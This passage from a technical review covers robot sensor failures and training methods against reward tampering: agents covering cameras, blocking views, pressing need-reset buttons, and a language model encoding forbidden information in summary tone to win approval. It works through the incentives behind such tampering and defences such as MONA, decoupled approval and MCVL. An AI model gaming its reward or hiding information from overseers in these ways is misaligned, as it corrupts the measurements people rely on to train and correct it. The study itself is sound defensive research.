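When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, GR00T without proprioception dropped the object more often with black images (42.7% of attempts) than with frozen ones (6.7%). Proprioception cut these rates to 6.7% and 4.0%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The physical arm touched something other than the block in two of its nine successes when the scene camera's image was black, so a robot can complete a task and still respond poorly to a sensor failure. Without proprioception, the arm failed every trial with a faulty scene camera. In simulation, freezing tended to push joints towards their limits, but the physical trials did not consistently reproduce this effect.

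### Why an old image can do more harm than no image

Suppose a camera shows the distance between a robot arm's gripper and a cup, and the arm repeatedly moves half that distance. If the cup is 10 cm away and the images are current, the arm moves 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and so on, and settles at the cup. If the image freezes at the start, it keeps showing 10 cm, so every move is 5 cm. The gripper reaches the cup after two moves and is 20 cm past it after six. A black image doesn't cause this overshoot because it shows no cup for the arm to move toward.

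Suh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the wrist camera's images were frozen. In the first 20 steps, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, roughly three seconds into the attempt, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. A frozen image also looks like an ordinary one, so the image itself gives the policy no cue to act cautiously.

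Old data can also destabilize a robot that uses no learned policy. On the sixth flight of the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, a glitch lost one navigation image and gave every later image the wrong timestamp. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the helicopter kept correcting errors that did not exist and pitched and rolled by more than 20 degrees. Ingenuity was flying at 4 m/s and taking 30 images a second, so a timestamp off by one image would shift its estimated position by 13 cm. It landed safely, partly because it was programmed to use only its motion sensors, not its camera, during the last part of every descent.

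### What two repairs gained and cost

In simulation, Suh and colleagues tried two ways of making π0.5 cope with a faulty camera. One was to retrain it with black images from one camera in 20% of the training samples. With proprioception, this raised success from 22% to 94% with a black scene camera, and from 21% to 73% with a black wrist camera. Success with frozen images, which the training did not include, also rose from 3% to 53% for the scene camera and from 0% to 30% for the wrist camera.

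But training with one camera blacked out did not protect against faults in the other, and it made some behaviour rougher. In policies without proprioception, training with the wrist camera blacked out raised the share of steps involving contact with other objects from 5.9% to 10.0% when wrist images froze, though it cut the share with excessive joint speed from 2.9% to 0.4%.

The other repair needs no retraining. When an image is entirely black or exactly repeats the previous one, a program replaces the network's internal representation of it with an average over normal images. When the scene camera froze, this raised the success rate from 6% to 68% and reduced contact with other objects. When the scene camera's image went black, the repair raised the success rate from 23% to 65%, but it also doubled the share of attempts that disturbed other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues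 suggest that the policy may treat the average as a real view and act on it.

Replacement lowered the success rate when the wrist camera failed around the time of the grasp, from 77% to 51% with black images and from 69% to 47% with frozen ones. The frozen image was probably still useful, because a wrist camera moves with the gripper and a held object looks much the same while the robot carries it. So the best response depends on what the robot is doing as well as on the fault.

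### Choosing a response

A robot has six main options, and each requires different information about the fault:

| Response | What the robot needs to know | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | That its current position is safe to keep | In flight, in mid-stride or in a lane of traffic |
| Slow down | Roughly how late or noisy the readings are | The readings have stopped for good |
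| Drop the faulty input | Which sensor has failed | No other sensor shows the object |
| Use another sensor | Which sensor has failed, and that the substitute does not share the fault | Both depend on the same cable or clock |
| Move to clear the view | That something is blocking a working camera, and which way is free | The camera is dead, so the arm moves blind for nothing |
| Ask for help | That it can wait safely | Many robots ask at once, or the network is down |

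Even for an arm on a table, an instruction to stop must also specify what the gripper should do. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one policy begin a task in simulation, then handed control to another that had learned not to do it. Some of the policies that took over left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. Liu and colleagues instead trained a policy to keep the arm still and repeat the last gripper command. It completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of attempts, against 99.7% for the original policy, and the experimenters recorded no drops or other physical incidents.

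This method was used only on tasks where a scripted hold had already proved safe. The cameras also worked throughout, so a scripted hold based on the joint sensors is the safer choice for a robot that has lost its cameras.

Stopping at every late image is too cautious. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated arm whose images always arrived three frames late. With no safeguard, the arm succeeded in 76.2% of attempts. A simple rule that held it still whenever images were old reduced this to zero, because the images were always old. Their system compares the motion in the images with the motion of the joints, then chooses between slowing down, planning fewer moves at a time, holding still and giving up. It succeeded in 86.0% of attempts with the delay. When the images froze completely, it gave up in all 2,000 attempts, making an average of two small movements after the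 freeze. With the stopping rule removed, the arm made about 259.

Dropping a camera works better if the policy has also been trained without it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies with some camera views marked as missing. If the scene cameras fail, a second network predicts what they would show. It also predicts the wrist camera's view, which the program can check against the real one. If this or another check fails, the policy continues without the predictions for the rest of the attempt.

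Jiang and colleagues switched cameras off 30% of the way through simulated tasks that each policy could normally complete. Training with their method raised the share of tasks that an earlier version of GR00T still completed from 16% to 46% without the wrist camera and from 24% to 52% without the scene cameras, but only from 5% to 15% with no cameras. The method did not help π0.5 when the wrist camera failed this early. On a physical AgiBot G2 robot, the trained version of GR00T did better than the original in every missing-camera condition, with ten trials per task and condition.

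Moving to clear the view is riskier, because the robot can't see while it moves. The safest direction is usually back along the path the arm has just taken, since that space was empty a moment ago. Yu and colleagues' system can make one small reverse movement before it holds still.

A robot that asks for help needs someone to answer in time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights in a day, and that a spike in requests caused delays that added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*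 (2025) said hundreds of stopped cars could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. The cars' sensors had not failed, but a fault that affects a whole fleet at once, such as a bad software update, could cause the same backlog of requests.

### How a fault can pay

Take the cleaning robot again, with its ten pieces of dirt, its 20 steps and its score of −45 for cleaning one piece per step. Suppose a detector now notices at once when the robot covers its lens, and the program ends the attempt. If the robot covers the lens at step 1, it scores 0, because it avoids every future penalty. A perfect detector therefore doesn't remove the incentive. What matters is how the program scores the steps after the alarm:

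| Scoring after the fault | Cover the lens at step 1 | Clean five pieces, then cover it |
|---|---|---|
| End the attempt and count nothing more | 0 | −35 |
| Give 0 for each missing step | 0 | −35 |
| Repeat the last reward | −200 | −110 |
| Add an estimate of what cleaning would have scored | −45 | −45 |
| End the attempt and charge 50 points | −50 | −85 |
| Charge 10 points for each missing step | −200 | −185 |

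(For a fault at step 1, "the last reward" is the −10 that the camera's initial view would give.)

Giving a robot zero reward after a fault can encourage or discourage faults, depending on the rewards the zero replaces. *DeepMimic* (2018) gives simulated characters zero reward for the rest of an attempt after a fall, which discourages falling because they would otherwise have kept earning reward. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a minimal test of this effect, in which an agent can keep moving between two states or end the attempt. The agent should continue if the reward for each step is +1 and end the attempt if it is −1.

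Robotics rewards often include penalties for force, energy or jerky movement, so a robot can easily score higher by ending an attempt early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this in a simulated pendulum task, where one local optimum was to end the attempt by driving the pendulum out of bounds. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) warns that when rewards are always negative, the usual practice of assigning zero value to the future once an attempt ends draws the learner back to endings it has already reached, even failures. Neither paper describes a robot that broke a sensor to escape penalties, but the same incentive would exist if a sensor fault ended the attempt.

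### Repeating, estimating or discarding the missing rewards

Repeating the last reward after a sensor fails removes the cleaning robot's gain from the failure, because its rewards improve as it works. This method doesn't work when a robot can briefly reach a high reward. A walking robot could reach its target speed, jolt its speed sensor until the alarm sounds, and then collect the full reward at every step while standing still.

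When an attempt ends for a reason unrelated to the task, it is standard to add an estimate of future reward to the score. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends this when time runs out. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library, uses such an estimate for attempts that stop early and zero for those that truly end. Adding the estimate seems fair for accidental faults too. But in the table, covering the lens scores the same as cleaning, so any overestimate makes covering it score higher. If the robot starts covering the lens on every attempt, it also stops collecting the data that would correct the estimate.

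Discarding an attempt after a sensor fails often gives the robot an incentive to cause the failure. Many algorithms make the actions in an attempt more or less likely in proportion to R − b, where R is the attempt's score and b is the average score. A discarded attempt changes nothing, so it has the same effect as an attempt that scores b. Suppose half the rooms have ten pieces of dirt, for a score of −45, and half have four, for a score of −6. The average is −25.5, so covering the lens in a room with ten pieces is like scoring −25.5 there instead of −45. If the robot did this in every such room, the average over the remaining attempts would rise to −6, while half the rooms stayed dirty. An algorithm that compares each attempt's score with a prediction for that room reduces this incentive, but the robot could still gain by causing a fault whenever an attempt starts to go badly.

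### Charging enough for a fault

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, studied learners whose attempts end when they break a constraint. They proved that if the reward for ending this way is low enough, the best policy is also the best one that obeys the constraint. If the constraint is "do not cause a sensor fault", a large enough penalty therefore means the robot gains nothing by causing one.

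A penalty of 50 for covering the lens is enough to deter the cleaning robot once it can clean a piece at every step, because −50 is worse than the −45 it would score by cleaning. It isn't enough for a beginner that needs two steps per piece and scores −100. Covering the lens would halve that robot's losses, and it might never learn to clean faster. The penalty for covering the lens has to exceed the future penalties the robot would get under its current policy, not just under the best one.

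Subtracting 10 points for each missing step works at every skill level. No step in this task can score below −10 unless the robot adds dirt, so replacing a step with −10 cannot raise the total. More generally, the program should give each missing step the lowest reward that the step could have earned. It should also stop counting the robot's rewards at the alarm. Otherwise, the robot could earn points by breaking its camera and waiting for a person to come help and clean the floor.

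The drawback is that accidental faults are penalized just as heavily. If the lens fogs up after ten perfect steps, the robot scores −145 instead of −45. If fogging is equally likely whatever the robot does, this mainly makes learning slower and noisier. But if the lens fogs more often in the kitchen, the robot may learn to avoid the kitchen. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* has a similar bias, because it gives any reward it has never observed the lowest possible value. It would reject an action whose result it can't observe even if that action led to the best outcome. To limit this, the algorithm also uses some of its attempts only to try to observe missing rewards.

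A graded penalty is gentler on small faults. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, cuts off future rewards with a probability that rises with the size of a violation, while the robot keeps moving. This gives the learner a signal for reducing the violation, which it would not get if every attempt were ended. The same method could work for a residual that is slightly too large, but only if the future rewards are positive. The cleaning robot benefits from losing its future rewards, which is why it would cover the lens.

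If someone can count the remaining dirt after a fault, the program can replace the assumed rewards with measured ones. The robot that covered its lens at step 1 would still score −200, because all ten pieces stayed on the floor. The robot whose lens fogged up after it had finished would score −45. The robot must not be able to affect the count, but the count is needed only for attempts in which a sensor failed.

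## Training methods that make tampering unprofitable

The rules for scoring a failed sensor apply only after a program detects the failure. Undetected tampering still increases a robot's reward, so researchers have also tried to change what the robot learns from. The simplest methods add a bonus or a penalty to the reward. Others calculate the reward from a sensor that the robot can't affect, or change the learning algorithm so that a false reading no longer reinforces the action that caused it.

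### Paying a robot to keep its target in view

If a robot might block its camera, a designer can pay it for keeping the target visible. Cheng, Agarwal and Fragkiadaki (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions*, tested this on a simulated Baxter arm that pushed an object to a target position while also moving its own camera. Up to three obstacles stood between the camera and the object. The robot lost 1 point per step until the object was within 2 cm of the target, which ended the attempt. In one version, it also gained 0.25 points for every step in which a detector found the object in the image. The success rates are averages over five training runs:

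| Camera | Visibility bonus | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned movement | No | 71.0% |
| Learned movement | Yes | 68.4% |
| Random movement | No | 55.7% |
| Fixed | No | 55.8% |

The bonus did not help, and the gap between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Learning where to put the camera helped, but moving it at random was no better than leaving it still.

The likely reason is that the robot already had an incentive to keep the object in view. It needed the object's detected position in order to push it, and the simulator computed the reward from the true position, so losing sight of the object could only lower the reward. The bonus also barely depended on the quality of the view. During training, a simulated detector found the object 92% of the time when only a fifth of it was visible, so a perfect view earned just 0.02 points more per step than a poor one. A visibility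 bonus matters more when the camera's output is used to compute the reward but isn't given to the policy, a case this experiment didn't test.

### Active vision since 2018

Two systems from 2026 learn camera movement from human demonstrations, so they have no visibility bonus to exploit. The first, *EgoReveal*, has two robot arms, one to carry the camera and one to handle the objects. The camera arm moves until the target passes a program's visibility check, then holds still while the other arm works. The program locates the target once, just after the camera stops, and keeps using that location. The system doesn't respond if something blocks the view again during the task.

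Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the drawer experiments, studied that situation in *Recovering the View*. Their policy controls two working arms and a third that carries the only camera. It learned five simulated tasks from 100 demonstrations each, in which an obstacle appeared at the start and at two fixed points in the task. The policy succeeded in 69.7% of attempts under those conditions. When up to six further obstacles appeared at unpredictable times, success fell to 20.3%. The second test had both more obstacles and less predictable timing, so it doesn't separate their effects. Luo and colleagues also report that, on a physical robot, the policy coped better with blocked views than earlier policies did.

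To find out whether the camera movement itself helped, they measured the visible share of the target:

V = target pixels visible with the obstacle / target pixels visible without it

The gain was V, the fraction of the target visible to the camera, minus the value V would have had if the camera had stayed where it was. For example, if 20% of the target was visible from the old position and 90% from the new one, the gain was 0.7. Regaining the view did not guarantee success, because the policy still had to use the camera's images.

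The policy never receives V, and computing V requires a simulator to render the scene without the obstacle. If V were the reward, a robot could score well while hiding the target behind its own arm. For example, if the arm covers 90 of the target's 100 pixels, the other 10 are visible with or without the obstacle, so V = 10/10 = 1.

### Staring at the target

Any bonus for visibility can teach a robot to watch the object instead of finishing the task. With Cheng and colleagues' numbers, the robot still loses 0.75 points per step while it watches, so finishing is better. But the bonus can favour a slower push, because the robot loses 9 points over 12 steps with the object in view and 10 points over 10 steps with it hidden. They warned that the policy might improve the view at the expense of pushing the object to the target.

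If the bonus is more than 1 point per step, the best policy is to stare at the target, because every step then brings a net gain and finishing ends those gains. A small bonus has the same effect when the robot is rewarded for the task only once. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for finishing and 0.25 for each step in which it sees the target. Finishing at step 10 earns 3.5 points, and staring for 50 steps earns 12.5.

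One fix is to reward changes in the target's visibility. The robot gains points when the target comes into view and loses the same number when it disappears, so the total bonus for an attempt equals the final visibility minus the initial visibility. Staring at the target for fifty steps therefore earns no more than staring at it for one. This caps the bonus, but the robot may still sacrifice the task to earn it.

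### A capped reward that still disrupted learning

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a capped reward in a simulated gridworld. The agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Success earns up to 1 point, and less if it takes longer. Metoyer added a homeostatic reward, meaning one for keeping internal needs low. The agent has three artificial needs, which grow slowly and fall when it sees something new, picks something up or opens a door. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the levels of the needs, then

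D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

extra reward = D before the step − D after it

Every need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. The rewards over an attempt add up to the initial D minus the final D, which can't be more than 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. Like taring a force sensor, this changes the number the reward depends on without making progress on the task. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the agent solved the task in 20 of 20 training runs without the reset action and in 1 of 20 with it.

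The reward did not favour this outcome. An attempt that fails the task can't earn more than 0.75 points, while the best solutions Metoyer computed were worth at least 1.48 on all 200 layouts checked, but the algorithm failed to find them. The agent pressed the reset in about 6% of steps, compared with 14% for a random choice among its seven actions, and its behaviour stayed close to random overall. The easy relief from the reset seems to have prevented the agent from learning anything else.

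Charging for each press fixed the problem once the price was high enough:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The necessary penalty therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values in between. On a smaller grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty reaches about 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, it presses once and still reaches the goal, whereas the learning agent usually failed. Even at 0.1, the agent learned more slowly than it did without the reset action, with an average success rate over training of 0.60 instead of 0.90.

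A penalty of 0.1 was probably enough because a competent agent reaches the goal before a second press is worth that much. Each need grows by 1/160 per step, so if nothing else relieves the needs, the value of another press exceeds a 0.01 penalty after ten steps but a 0.1 penalty only after thirty. The shortest solutions take 9 to 26 steps.

A reward can also look safe because nobody has tested it with the exploit available. Metoyer's follow-up paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), used 1,560 training runs to search for rewards that helped agents learn in simulated tasks without a reset action. On the key-and-door task, one of the selected rewards gave a success rate of 0.829, averaged over training. With a free reset action, the rate was 0.136, lower than with no extra reward. Similarly, a designer who tests a visibility bonus with a fixed camera will learn little about how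 the bonus works when the robot can turn the camera.

### Penalties that miss some of the tampering

Metoyer's program charged for every press, because it could see which action the agent chose. Tampering on a robot rarely has its own button. If a detector catches tampering with probability d, a penalty of c removes the incentive only when

d × c > the points gained by tampering

The cleaning robot described earlier scores −45 by cleaning and 0 by covering its lens at the first step, a gain of 45. A penalty of 50 outweighs that gain if the detector always works. If the detector catches only 80% of cases, the expected penalty is 40, so the robot still scores higher on average by covering its lens. The penalty would then have to be more than 56.25.

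Raising the penalty doesn't help if the robot can tamper in a way the detector never catches. The cleaning robot could park facing a blank wall, where the images are sharp, fresh and free of dirt. Training would then replace the detected form of tampering with this one, and alarms would fall to zero. A higher penalty also makes each false alarm reduce the reward more, which can make a robot too cautious to learn, as happened when the simulated Shadow hand avoided all contact.

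Penalties for overloading a sensor have a similar gap. A program can penalize the robot for each step in which a force reading is at its maximum. This catches a hard press if the sensor is zeroed correctly, but can miss one if the sensor reads too low.

Detection is much easier in some software tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested language models that could cheat on number puzzles only by editing a file, so comparing the file with the original caught every case. Penalizing cheating kept it low while the models continued to get better at the puzzles, and reduced cheating on a separate set of programming problems from 38% to 15%. To detect tampering this way, a robot's program would need an equally reliable record of what the camera should have seen.

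### Scoring with a sensor the robot can't reach

If the robot can't affect the sensor that scores it, the program doesn't need to detect tampering. Ideally, the sensor is out of the robot's reach, so the robot can't jolt, cover or recalibrate it. The policy also shouldn't see the sensor's readings, because it could use them to adjust its behaviour from moment to moment to suit the sensor's current errors.

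The Open Ant is a small robot on the floor, so it can't touch its overhead webcam. However, a robot can still block the view of a camera it can't touch. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the ball did this without touching the camera.

Hiding the readings from the policy doesn't remove the incentive to exploit their errors either, because the reward still carries information about them. In the drawer experiment, the simulated policy never saw the reward camera's images but still learned to open the wrong drawer.

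A stricter method keeps the separate sensor out of the reward and uses it only to check results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. If the reward rises while the separate measurement falls, people can stop training. In simulation, Luo and colleagues use their visibility measure only as a check, and Arefin and Tiryaki did the same with the force sensor under the gel in their physical ultrasound experiment.

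This protection weakens each time someone uses the checking sensor to choose between policies. If 20 policies are equally good and the check's random error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest-scoring policy will look about 9 points better than it is. Choosing from thousands of policies would select for errors in the checking sensor, just as training selects for errors in the reward sensor.

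An expensive sensor can also correct the reward without measuring every attempt. If m is the score from the robot's own sensors and a is the score from the separate sensor, a program can check a random fraction q of attempts and use

reward = m + (a − m)/q for a checked attempt, and m for the others

On average, this score equals a. When the cleaning robot covers its lens at the first step, m is 0 and a is −200. If one attempt in ten were checked, the robot would score −2,000 on the checked attempts and 0 on the rest, which averages −200. Learning would be slow because the scores would be noisy, with a standard deviation of 600 points for the same behaviour. The method also fails if the robot can tell in advance which attempts someone will check.

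Someone also has to buy, calibrate and maintain separate sensors, and the robot can earn reward only where they work. The physical quadruped in *A Walk in the Park* had to stop using its virtual-reality tracker when it went outdoors. If the robot can reach a separate sensor, it can also gain more from tampering with it than with a shared one, as in the charging-dock example.

### Decoupled approval

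Sometimes a robot can influence every sensor and supervisor. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) designed a learning rule for this case in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. It uses approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term effects. At each step, the policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. The update then makes the scored action more or less likely, depending on the score.

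Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which scores 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The agent currently chooses each option half the time. The average scores it receives are:

| Action | True approval | Standard learning | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In standard learning, tampering raises its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent is equally likely to tamper whether the supervisor is scoring working or tampering, so tampering adds 5 to the average score of both, and working stays ahead by 1. The supervisor doesn't need to notice the tampering or understand how it works.

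The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every score. Blocking a camera with an arm may not meet this condition, because the blocked view can make one action look good and another look bad. If tampering replaces every score with the same number, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but it also learns nothing while tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that the same team designed in 2020 to study tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled versions avoided it and still did the task well. The supervisor was a program that gave accurate approval, so the experiment tested the learning rule and not the difficulty of obtaining good judgements.

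Decoupled approval needs feedback on actions the robot didn't take, which its sensors can't provide by themselves. A camera can record what happened after the arm moved left, but not what would have happened if it had moved right. A person or a trained model therefore has to judge those actions.

### Camera Dropbox and short horizons

The method in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) also uses approval, but it scores the action the agent takes. The agent learns only from the immediate result of each action, and an overseer who thinks further ahead judges whether the action is useful.

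The researchers tested it in Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid. There is a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards it. The grid also contains two boxes, and the agent is supposed to push one into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. The attempt ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole, or after 50 steps.

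The agent can get around this by pushing one box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera. The camera then doesn't see the other box go in, so the attempt continues and the agent can push in the blocking box as well. If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 16, the scores are:

- intended solution: 1 − 0.06 = 0.94
- blocking the camera: 2 − 0.16 = 1.84

The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera is always worth the delay. The designers' intended reward subtracts a point for the second box, so the exploit scores −0.16 under it. The experimenters built in this exploit, but the agent had to discover how to use it.

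In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action that blocks the camera gets credit for the second box many steps later. MONA removes that credit. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest value of

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In the main experiments, the overseer was a program that computed the best policy for the intended reward and based its approval of each action on how well that policy could do afterwards. Suppose one push leaves a box three steps from the hole, and another blocks the camera but leaves the nearest box six steps away. The first push is worth −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96 and the second is worth −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93, so the agent makes the first. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the second push as tampering, because that push gets less approval anyway.

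Noise can easily hide a gap of 0.03. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well. Looking too far ahead brought back the exploit, but an intermediate number of steps worked even with large errors. The method also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera on every attempt. That agent unlearned the behavior about as quickly as a new agent learned the task.

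MONA gives less protection when tampering increases reward immediately. In its first step, the cleaning robot loses 9 points if it cleans and none if it covers the lens. The overseer's approval must therefore favour cleaning by more than 9 points, which requires the overseer to recognise that a covered lens is harmful.

The overseer must also base approval on the action itself, not on its measured result. The researchers showed this with a language model that summarised loan applications and then decided on them without being allowed to use the applicant's nationality. When approval depended on the outcome of a fixed model's decision, the model being trained learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, an overseer who judges a robot's actions from the reward camera's later footage could approve actions that block the camera's view.

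### When a program has to learn what to approve

The perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox already knew the intended solution. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens without one. Heath first confirmed the original result from the data that the MONA researchers had released, without repeating the full neural-network training:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behaviour |
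|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best new run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath trained two classifiers on examples of behaviour in the grid. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended solution, and the other the probability that it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

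The agent never exploited the camera, but it also usually failed to put a box in the hole. This run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that struggles to push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. Longer training could have improved the intended behaviour or brought back the tampering, so the absence of tampering here is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

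### Testing an experience before learning from it

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the method that Opryshko and colleagues developed, needs no overseer during training. It predicts how each suspicious experience would change the policy, and discards the experience if the change looks bad by the agent's current standards. An experience here is one step, consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The agent already has a Q-function and a reward model, which here predicts the reward for an action. For each new experience, the program does the following:

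1. **Compare.** If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the program stores the experience for training as usual.
2. **Forecast.** Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and gives them the same amount of further training. One copy's training data includes the new experience, and the other's doesn't.
3. **Score.** It lets both copies act and estimates their returns as r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿQ, where r̂ is the predicted reward and Q stands for everything after step n.
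4. **Decide.** If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the program stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new attempt.

The simulated Ant gets thousands of bonus points for hard footfalls at speed. The first such bonus is far from the prediction, so the program runs the forecast, in which one copy learns to seek hard footfalls. The reward model learned from ordinary movement, where points come from running forward, so it gives that copy a lower score and the program discards the experience.

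The forecast has to be long enough for the policy to change, which took 5,000 training updates in the gridworld tests. Checking the policy after a single update didn't reliably prevent exploitation, because by the time the behaviour changed, the agent's own estimates had already come to favour exploitation. The second copy is also needed because when Opryshko and colleagues compared a forecast with the current policy instead, the forecast sometimes scored better just because it had trained for longer.

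Replacing the reward of a rejected experience with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the experience. The stored penalties kept later forecasts from including the exploit, so the program could no longer predict where a new experience would lead.

### Results, starting data and cost

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on seven simulated tasks, each with a deliberate exploit. Four were gridworlds, three of them from earlier studies, and the others were the modified arm, Ant and HalfCheetah. The standard learners exploited the false rewards, but in all seven tasks MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

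MCVL needs some initial experience without tampering, because otherwise the agent can't tell the task from the exploit. In the gridworlds, the agent got this experience in a version of the task with the exploit removed. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough, but without any, MCVL did no better than the standard learner. For the arm, Ant and HalfCheetah, random movement was enough because it almost never triggered the false rewards. It would not be enough for a robot that often blocks its camera by accident.

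MCVL had the most difficulty with the task that most resembles a covered camera. In this task, an agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the forecasts used a world model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. If tampering corrupts both the reward and everything else the agent can observe, comparing them doesn't help.

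Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated return of both copies is within ε of the true value, storing an experience lowers the true return of the forecast policy by at most 2ε. But this limit applies to one comparison at a time. A slowly growing sensor error might never differ enough from the prediction to trigger a check, and the reward model would keep adjusting to it. The experiments used sudden false rewards, so they don't show how MCVL handles drift.

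The checks also made training take 1.8 times as long as usual on the arm, 3.0 times as long on the Ant and 4.2 times as long on the HalfCheetah, where training time rose from 65 minutes to 272.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues trained the reward model on the starting data, froze it, and then used its predictions instead of the measured reward. This method made no forecasts and stored every experience. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed on the tomato task, although that comparison isn't fair because the method had no access to the tomatoes' true condition. It also failed in a gridworld where the agent is penalized for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, with nine of ten runs doing worse than the worst run with the true reward.

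Freezing the reward model prevents later tampering from changing what the agent values, but it also keeps the model's mistakes in place. In one Ant run, the policy found movements for which the frozen model predicted an impossibly high return, and its true performance collapsed. A fixed image classifier had a similar weakness on the physical Sawyer arm. The frozen model probably did better in most of these tasks because its input was a short list of positions and speeds, which is less likely to be unfamiliar than a camera image.

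Another common precaution is to keep the policy close to a known safe one by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between them. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any size of penalty would make the best honest policy score higher than both the safe policy and the exploit. In the gridworld with the supervisor, a suitable size existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they measured distance and turned the learned values into a policy. In another gridworld, where a switch made worthless rocks look valuable, no size worked, because any penalty large enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the honest improvement.

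### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumptions | Where researchers tested it against tampering or blocked views |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility bonus | A better view helps the task, and watching never pays more than finishing | Simulated arm |
| Tampering penalty | A program detects every profitable way of tampering | Simulated gridworld |
| Separate reward sensor | The robot can't affect the sensor or its line of sight | No direct test among the studies described here |
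| Decoupled approval | A supervisor can judge actions that didn't happen, and tampering changes every score equally | Simulated 3D environment |
| MONA | Tampering takes several steps to pay, and an overseer can judge actions without seeing their results | Simulated gridworld |
| MCVL | The starting data are clean, and the agent's estimates rank the task above the exploit | Seven simulated tasks |
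| Frozen reward model | The starting data already show what the task rewards | The same seven tasks |

Physical robots such as the Open Ant have learned from external sensors, but those experiments didn't test whether the robots would tamper with the sensors. The best evidence on hardware comes from a method not in the table, which worked on the Sawyer arm. It trains an image classifier with the policy's own attempts as negative examples.

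Approval would be hard to provide on a physical robot. An arm that receives 20 commands a second for 20 seconds takes 400 actions, far more than a person could judge one at a time. Judging one-second movements instead would reduce that to 20 judgments, but an arm can swing in front of a camera and collect a false reward in one second, and MONA doesn't prevent tampering within a single step. A trained model could judge every command, but Heath's short runs don't show whether an agent can learn a task well from such a model.

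MCVL is hard to use on a real robot because of its forecasts. With the gridworld settings, each check runs both copies through 20 trials of 30 steps, or 1,200 steps in all. At 20 steps a second, the robot would have to move for a minute per check, and one of the copies may have just learned to damage a sensor. A learned model of the world could replace the real movements, which worked in the one gridworld where Opryshko and colleagues tried it. Clean starting data are easier to get. A technician can inspect and calibrate the sensors, record some supervised practice, and check the sensors again before the robot learns from it. A frozen reward model needs little more than that, so it is the easiest of these methods to try first on hardware. A separate sensor should be included to show whether the policy has started to exploit the model's mistakes.

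## Lessons for measurement outside robotics

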